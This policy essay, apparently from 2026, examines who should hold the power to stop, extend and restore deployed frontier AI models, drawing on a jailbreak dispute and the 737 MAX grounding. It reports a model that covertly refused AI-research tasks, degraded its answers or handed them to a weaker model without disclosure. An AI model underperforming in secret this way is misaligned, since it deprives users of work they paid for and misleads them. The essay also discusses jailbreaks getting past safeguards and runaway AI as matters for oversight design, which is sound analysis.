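| Remedy for error | Depends on the contract | Access returns, usually without payment | Same as an agency | Same as an agency | Sometimes money, from a bond |

A court comes closest to meeting the whole list. Under US federal rules, a party seeking a preliminary injunction must normally offer security, often a bond, which can compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. But federal agencies are exempt, and the money would go to the wrongly restrained developer, not its customers.

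The first requirement is harder to meet than it looks, even when the danger is obvious. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to a runaway AI system quickly. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, the officials' realistic option would be to go to court.

Rasser proposes a ladder of proportionate responses. A narrow jailbreak would call for a repair and monitoring, and a moderate increase in what attackers can do would call for narrower access and more logging. The government could impose temporary restrictions when people can bypass the safeguards on a highly dangerous ability, and would reserve emergency orders for acute threats.

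Developers are weakest on giving notice and reasons. A day or so after Fable 5's public release, researchers complained that it secretly handled some AI research tasks worse. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the model refused requests, gave degraded answers or passed the work to a weaker model, and that the documentation did not mention this. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, said that losing access "in an under the table fashion is appalling" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic gave up the secrecy after the backlash but kept the restriction. Limiting a new model is not strictly revocation, but a developer could restrict an older model in the same way. Limiting help with AI research may well be justified, but hiding the limit kept researchers from challenging it or switching to another model, and some paid for work that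 the model had quietly done badly.

### When officials plead secrecy or urgency

One peer defended the June order in the House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the US government had acted urgently on security flaws, had used "the legislation that was available to them" and had no hidden agenda. On this view, procedural requirements are desirable but can be set aside when a government needs to act quickly.

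An emergency justifies skipping only prior notice and a prior hearing. If attackers are already using a model, whoever holds the power to revoke it cannot wait for the developer's written reply, and a warning to customers might reach the attackers too. But legislators can settle the legal basis, the standard and the maximum length of an emergency order years in advance, and reasons, an appeal and a remedy can follow within days. Keeping the order proportionate matters more in an emergency because nobody outside has yet checked the decision.

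Rasser's 72-hour emergency review would save time by testing one specific claim against results CAISI already has. By his count, the agency has completed more than 40 evaluations and has pre-release testing agreements with five developers. Such a review would have suited the June jailbreak better than it would suit a wholly new kind of attack. CAISI also has only about 30 staff.

The need for secrecy can justify withholding evidence from the public, but a judge and a lawyer with a security clearance can still see it. The hardest case is a filter whose exact trigger, if published, would show attackers which question to ask. The developer can announce that a restriction exists, roughly what it covers and how to complain, without publishing the trigger. More secrecy than this would be legitimate on Raz's account if it led to better decisions, but not for long on Buchanan and Keohane's, because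 outsiders could never find out whether it did.

### Who lost access in June

There is little evidence about how losing Fable 5 affected hospitals. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to it. Maldonado attributes a similar statement to "British lawmakers". Neither source names a hospital or describes harm to a patient. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so hospitals had little time to build anything essential on it.

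Legion LegalTech, which sued over the order, gave the most detailed account of harm to a business. It told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company cannot regain the competitive ground it loses during a suspension, according to Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026). Legion dropped the case before any judge tested that claim. The claim is probably exaggerated, since Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. An error message in a user's log on Willison's blog (2026) listed one of them, Opus 4.8, as a substitute.

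Security teams lost more because they wanted the abilities that set these models apart. Signers of the open letter to the White House, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the internet pioneer Paul Vixie, complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Fortune, 2026). Katie Moussouris told her followers that any repair that blocked the jailbreak would make the model less useful for defense, according to Axios. The new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests, which partly supports her claim. Other developers may now remove such abilities before release to avoid a similar order, and defenders would then lose them without any revocation.

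Some of the harm falls on people who lost nothing in June. Maldonado expects careful buyers to split their work among suppliers, pay for backups and hesitate before using the most capable American models in critical operations. Part of this is waste, but some of it is prudent, and customers should have done it anyway because a technical failure could also have taken the models offline.

### What dependent users are owed

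Users are owed notice unless it would help an attacker. If a developer plans to withdraw a capability over a few weeks, it can tell customers the date and the reason. In an emergency, it should tell them at the cutoff what has stopped, roughly why, and when they will next hear from it. This takes very little effort and lets a customer such as a hospital decide whether to wait or switch to another system.

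Users have a more limited claim to continuity. A hospital cannot reasonably insist on keeping a model that endangers others, but it can ask for a safe substitute. Moving users to an older model, as Anthropic's error message suggested, would satisfy most of them if the older model does not share the fault. Where no substitute exists and people could die because of an interruption, whoever holds the power to revoke should allow a short, monitored exemption. In return, customers with critical services should test their backups, since no developer can promise that its model will never fail.

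Compensation is the most difficult of the three. Legion said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). But a supplier that cuts off access because the government orders it to usually has a good defense to a breach-of-contract claim, so its customers may have nobody to sue but the government. Taxpayers have little reason to compensate customers for a justified stop, because nobody has a right to profit from a dangerous tool, but if the stop was wrongful, uncompensated customers bear the loss from the government's mistake.

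Officials might hesitate to order a necessary stop if a mistake could mean paying compensation. Congress could reduce that risk by paying from a general fund instead of the agency's budget and by covering only direct losses. Lost competitive advantage, the main harm Legion alleged, would be too speculative to include. The US Department of Agriculture similarly pays farmers for flocks it orders destroyed to contain bird flu, which also gives them less reason to hide an outbreak. Paying developers for a stopped model could likewise encourage disclosure, but it would also reward careless developers, so customers have a stronger claim to compensation.

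### Users who have no vote

The order treated Americans and foreigners differently, which few governments had seen happen with software they used every day. Maldonado concludes that American AI became "a revocable dependency that Washington can cut off without warning". Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europeans had "always known" about this dependency "but never really felt" it. The order showed that Washington was willing to cut off access, even to a product it had helped to test.

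Politicians were quick to warn against relying on AI that others can cut off. In Nolan's account, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. The Finnish member of the European Parliament Aura Salla said that Europe cannot keep building on access that a foreign government can end overnight. In July, a House of Commons committee warned that British scientists could lose key technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). Hosting the computers at home doesn't solve the problem if foreign companies own them. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* estimates that Britain hosts about 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only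 about 0.1 percent.

If a country builds its own model, its voters can remove a government that misuses the power to revoke it. That improves accountability, but the model may be much weaker. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, trails its American rivals. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the House of Lords that the institute could train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", which is hardly enough for a frontier model. Wachter favors smaller and more efficient models, and doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify a race. Smaller models may be enough for many hospitals and offices, but not for a security team that needs the strongest model available.

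Foreigners also have an interest in Washington using its power to revoke models. A French hospital can lose a model because of an American order, but criminals can also attack the hospital with an American model that Washington has left running. The hospital has no vote in either decision. A rule that orders bind only people in the issuing country would therefore protect foreign users at the expense of the people some of them might attack, both abroad and in the United States.

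Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the consent of democratic states could substitute for a world election. Rasser proposes that allied governments first recognize one another's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and eventually coordinate their export controls. He would start with the ten governments in an existing international network of AI testing bodies. His plan would give allies better evidence but no say in a decision to stop an AI capability. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, which would give them more bargaining power.

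The international declarations of 2026 add little about how to stop a system. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The United States did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no common risk limits, so they have no agreed point at which they must stop a model. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Governments would still have to negotiate whether the overseers could stop a system.

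A world body with the power to revoke would be more legitimate in principle than one government acting alone, but if every major state had a veto, each could protect its own companies. In the meantime, an American statute could do more for foreign users by letting them appeal on the same terms as Americans, requiring officials to share the evidence with allied testing bodies when they issue an order, and opening exemptions to vetted organizations abroad. In June, the first organizations to get Mythos 5 back were all in the United States.

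## Combining the holders: emergency stop, review and return to service

Stopping a model, keeping it off and putting it back into service are different decisions, and no candidate holder is good at all of them. A developer or an agency can stop a model within hours, but may have its own reasons for exaggerating the danger or playing it down. A quorum or a court is slower but can compare both sides' evidence. Several reformers therefore want to split these decisions among different holders.

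The best argument for combining the holders is that the right decision can change as the evidence improves. Suppose a shutdown causes users 1 unit of harm a day, and leaving a dangerous model on causes 100 units a day. If officials see a 5 percent chance that an alarm is genuine, leaving the model on has an expected harm of 5 units a day, so they should stop it. Three days later, tests have lowered their estimate to 0.5 percent. The expected harm of leaving the model on is then half a unit a day, so it should return to service. The official who ordered the stop may be slow to accept this, because ending it can look like admitting a mistake. The developer has the opposite bias, since it earns money again as soon as someone accepts its repair.

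The main drawback of dividing the power is unclear responsibility. Executive Order 14409 gives AI security tasks to five officials without naming a lead, as Perez points out, and the June order came from the Commerce Secretary, who was not one of them. Under the EU's AI Act, four parties can halt or withdraw a high-risk system. The Act specifies the order in which they must inform one another but not the order in which they must act, and it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

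A handover between two parties can also make a stopped system dangerous. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept pressurized. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

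### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators already treat a stop as a series of separate decisions. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019. The European regulator and others followed on March 12. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was the last of the main regulators to act, on March 13. Its order took effect immediately but let aircraft in flight continue to their next planned landing. The FAA acted on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause.

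The faults were in the design of the aircraft's flight-control software, which interacted badly with a sensor and with the pilots, and in the process that had certified it. Fixing them required new software, new training and recertification. The FAA lifted its ban on November 18, 2020, just over 20 months after imposing it, but each aircraft still needed a list of corrections before it could fly.

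| Step | Who held it for the 737 MAX | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Each regulator, for its own airlines and airspace | The European Commission can order a model's withdrawal; US law names nobody |
| Investigation | Accident investigators independent of the airline and the manufacturer | None |
| Fix | Boeing | The developer |
| Validation | The FAA | CAISI tested Anthropic's repair in June, but no law required it |
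| Conditional return | The FAA set the conditions, and airlines had to meet them for each aircraft | No law says who may approve a return, or on what evidence |

The FAA also grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013, after two battery incidents, and let airlines fly it again once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. In both cases the FAA required proof that the risk was gone before the aircraft could return to service, and did not set a return date or make the return depend on the end of the accident investigation.

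Anthropic and the government improvised a similar sequence of withdrawal, repair, testing and staged return in June 2026, but Perez finds no AI law that would have required it. The EU's AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to halt "in a safe state", but it does not define that state, and no authority can order a running system into it. AI users such as hospitals also depend more on their suppliers than airlines do, because they cannot inspect the models they use, while airlines employ their own engineers and collect their own flight data.

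The precedent is better evidence for separating the steps than for separating the holders, because the FAA ordered the American halt, validated the repair and approved the return. But it also shows the danger of relying on one holder. The FAA had let Boeing check its own aircraft, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, and was the last to act. Other regulators did not need its consent to act, so passengers elsewhere were safer.

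China's order grounded aircraft only in China, but an order to the developer of a hosted AI model can switch the model off everywhere, so letting every regulator act alone would cause more needless stops than in aviation. It is also harder to prove that a model is safe again than that an aircraft is, because testers can check a modified battery but cannot try every prompt that might get past a filter.

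### The 2026 proposals

Perez would require everyone who controls a place where an AI agent can be halted to maintain the means of halting it and to use them when ordered. A plan made before the agent goes into use would bind them all. In an emergency, the supervising agency could order cloud companies, hosting services and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests to interrupt a particular activity if that was necessary to avert serious, imminent harm.

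Each order would have to give reasons and limit the disruption to other users. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. It would also state the conditions for resuming service and who may certify that the developer has met them. Anyone affected could get a prompt review. Perez leaves the length of the period to legislators. The proposal would fix the worst defects of the June order, but a single agency would still decide both whether to stop a system and whether to extend the stop.

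Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to own every consequential decision. Before anyone acts, a record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still undo it. An outside supervisor would work inside each laboratory with an employee's access and take concerns to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

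The supervisor could also block the start of training runs above a set size, the release of models above a set level of capability, and the operation of autonomous agents outside a sandbox. These powers do not include withdrawing a model that the public already uses, although the third might cover some agents in use. For later rules, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend, a fast appeal, and a published record of every override. The supervisor would also have to record its decisions not to act, which would make failures to revoke easier to find.

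Under the proposal, each laboratory would for now record its decisions and publish who holds each power, how long each new system took to build and to check, and which checks it must finish before its next major step. A later contract would establish the emergency stop. It would take effect once enough laboratories had signed, so that the first to sign would not fall behind its rivals.

**Amodei's embedded evaluators.** This is the only proposal already in use. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The essay committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.

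These evaluators cannot stop anything. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority over it held by METR, the first evaluator to receive this access. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October that no laboratory had yet described who outside the company could stop anything. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and six companies signed on September 29, recommends outside auditors but has no provision for halting a system.

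The evaluators' main power is to publish, and the company can limit that too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers advance faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

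OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking companies to give evaluators full editorial control and never to make payment depend on the findings. Those conditions would make an evaluator's warning more credible, but someone else would still have to act on it.

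Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government block a model after a third party has assessed it, but only for unacceptable risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. The law would also have to guard against political favoritism. Amodei later included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation in his November essay, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A law could make the evaluators' access harder to withdraw, and they could then give independent evidence to whoever has the power to stop a model.

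### An illustrative design

The illustrative design below combines parts of these proposals. Its time limits are guesses that legislators would need to test.

| Stage | Who decides | Time limit | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | The developer or the Department of Homeland Security, alone | 72 hours | The stop ends |
| Extension | Three of five independent holders | 14 more days | The stop ends |
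| Review | One designated federal court | Before the extension ends | The stop ends |
| Return to service | A licensed evaluator chosen by the court | 10 days after the developer submits a repair | The developer can ask the court to end the stop |

The five holders could be the developer, CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, an independent evaluator and a representative of users. One named person would sign each decision and give reasons. Each holder would have to choose the narrowest measure that deals with the danger, such as blocking an account or filtering one ability.

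The evaluator that approves the return to service must not have voted on the stop or have other business with the developer. In his June essay, Amodei suggests that the government could authorize private organizations to test models and inspect those organizations. Connecticut plans to try this idea from 2027 to 2030. It may approve up to five organizations to verify AI models, though developers need not take part.

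At first, the stop order expires on a set date, and the model returns unless someone acts to keep it off. This is the better rule at the start because the evidence is weak and officials might use delay as a punishment. But a dangerous model should not return merely because a date has passed, so once a court has heard both sides and upheld the stop, the model stays off until its return is approved.

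The developer can always keep its own model off for longer, since no holder can make it offer a product. But the law could protect the developer from customers' claims only while a valid stop is in force. After that, the developer would have to justify the withdrawal under its contracts.

### Rules for return to service

The holders who extend a stop should write down the conditions for ending it, so that the developer knows what to repair. As with the 787, the test should be whether the repair removes the danger. The developer should not have to explain everything about the model, or meet a higher standard than the one applied to comparable models still in use.

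Even a clear standard can mislead. Suppose testers try a jailbreak 300 times against a repaired model and it never works. If the attempts are independent, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that the jailbreak works less than 1 percent of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But by the same arithmetic, an attacker whose jailbreak works 1 percent of the time has about a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once in 300 attempts. The developer should therefore also have to show that it detects repeated attempts and blocks the accounts behind them.

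The evaluator should also try variations on the original technique and measure how many harmless requests the repair blocks. It could approve a return in stages, first to vetted organizations and then to the public. Between these stages, the developer would report any new bypass to the evaluator, which could pause the return but not begin a new stop on its own.

### A fast cyberattack

Suppose a criminal's agents, running on a hosted model, break into a hospital's network at noon on a Saturday. The developer recognizes the traffic and blocks the accounts within minutes. If it hesitates, the Department of Homeland Security can order it to act. Nobody has to assemble a quorum until noon on Tuesday. The block can't wait for one, because an attack like the one on Hugging Face can spread through a network within hours.

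By Tuesday the holders would know much more. If blocking the accounts ended the attack, they could let the stop lapse. If the model had found a way around its safeguards that other users could copy, they would probably extend a restriction on its hacking abilities and leave the rest in use.

The design does less to address damage already done, such as stolen passwords and installed programs. The hospital and its cloud provider must deal with those, so Perez's duties at each site matter as much for this damage as the choice of holder.

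The design fails if nobody knows which model the attacking agents are using, which was the case at Hugging Face. The department could stop every leading model for 72 hours, but defenders would lose access to those models too, and the attackers might be using an open-weight model anyway. Requiring every developer to search its logs as soon as an attack is reported would be more useful than a wider power to stop models.

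### A disputed jailbreak

Under this design, the emergency stop in the June dispute would have expired on June 15. By then the holders could have read Amazon's report and tried the technique on weaker models, as Anthropic did. If they had reached the same findings, they would probably have refused an extension, and both models could have returned more than two weeks earlier than Fable 5 did.

At the vote on extension, the government would have to meet Maldonado's test by showing that the capability is not already available elsewhere. Officials may not have time to test other models before an emergency stop, but after three days they have little excuse for not having done so.

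The holders might still extend the stop out of caution, because people will blame a holder who releases a model that then causes harm, but few will notice one who keeps a safe model off for another two weeks. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, and they propose judging decisions by their quality rather than their outcome. That helps only if reviewers keep to this standard after a disaster.

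With an extension, the stop could have lasted until June 29, one day before the government lifted its controls. In that case, the design would have saved users almost no time. But it would have produced written reasons and a court ruling, which would have helped settle the next dispute.

### A politically motivated order

Suppose an administration wants to punish a developer that has criticized it, and orders an emergency stop on a flimsy pretext. The holders refuse to extend the stop, and the model returns after 72 hours. That is much better than an open-ended order, but three days may be enough to punish the company if they fall just before an election or during its stock-market listing.

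Officials could also repeat the stop. One 72-hour stop a month would keep a model off for 36 days a year without a vote. A ban on reusing the same evidence would help, but officials could find another pretext. A stronger rule would require the department to get one holder's consent before stopping a developer's models again within a year of the holders rejecting an order. This would slow the response to a later, genuine emergency, although the developer could still stop its models on its own.

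The administration might avoid the procedure by using export controls, as it did in June, or by informally asking the company to withdraw a model. Congress could make the new procedure the only lawful way to order a hosted model out of service. It could not prevent informal requests, but it could require the company and the agency to record them.

An administration could also protect an ally's dangerous model by never ordering a stop. If the developer does not act either, there is no stop for the holders to extend. One remedy would be to let any two holders jointly impose the first 72-hour stop. Perez suggests a milder remedy. If a business that uses the model provided credible evidence, the regulator would have to decide within a fixed period whether to act, and give its reasons.

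### A developer that refuses

All three cases assume that the developer obeys. If it leaves the model running, the department can seek fines and a court order, but both take time. Under Perez's proposal, the department could also order the cloud company to cut off the developer's servers. That works only when the developer rents its computers from a company that will cooperate. If the developer owns its data centers, chips that need renewed permission to run would help, but only if they were already installed.

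A contract is weaker still because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues concede, a laboratory facing a costly stop could leave the agreement, restructure itself or move the work to another country. They want investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business, but accept that this will bind only those willing to comply. Internet companies had the same problem when they worked together to contain the Conficker worm, which began to spread in 2008. Perez quotes a participant who said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

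A developer might also pretend to comply by closing the public service while still running the model for itself or a favored customer. Outsiders would see only that the service had stopped. An embedded evaluator could discover the deception and tell the court, provided the developer could not end the evaluator's access first.
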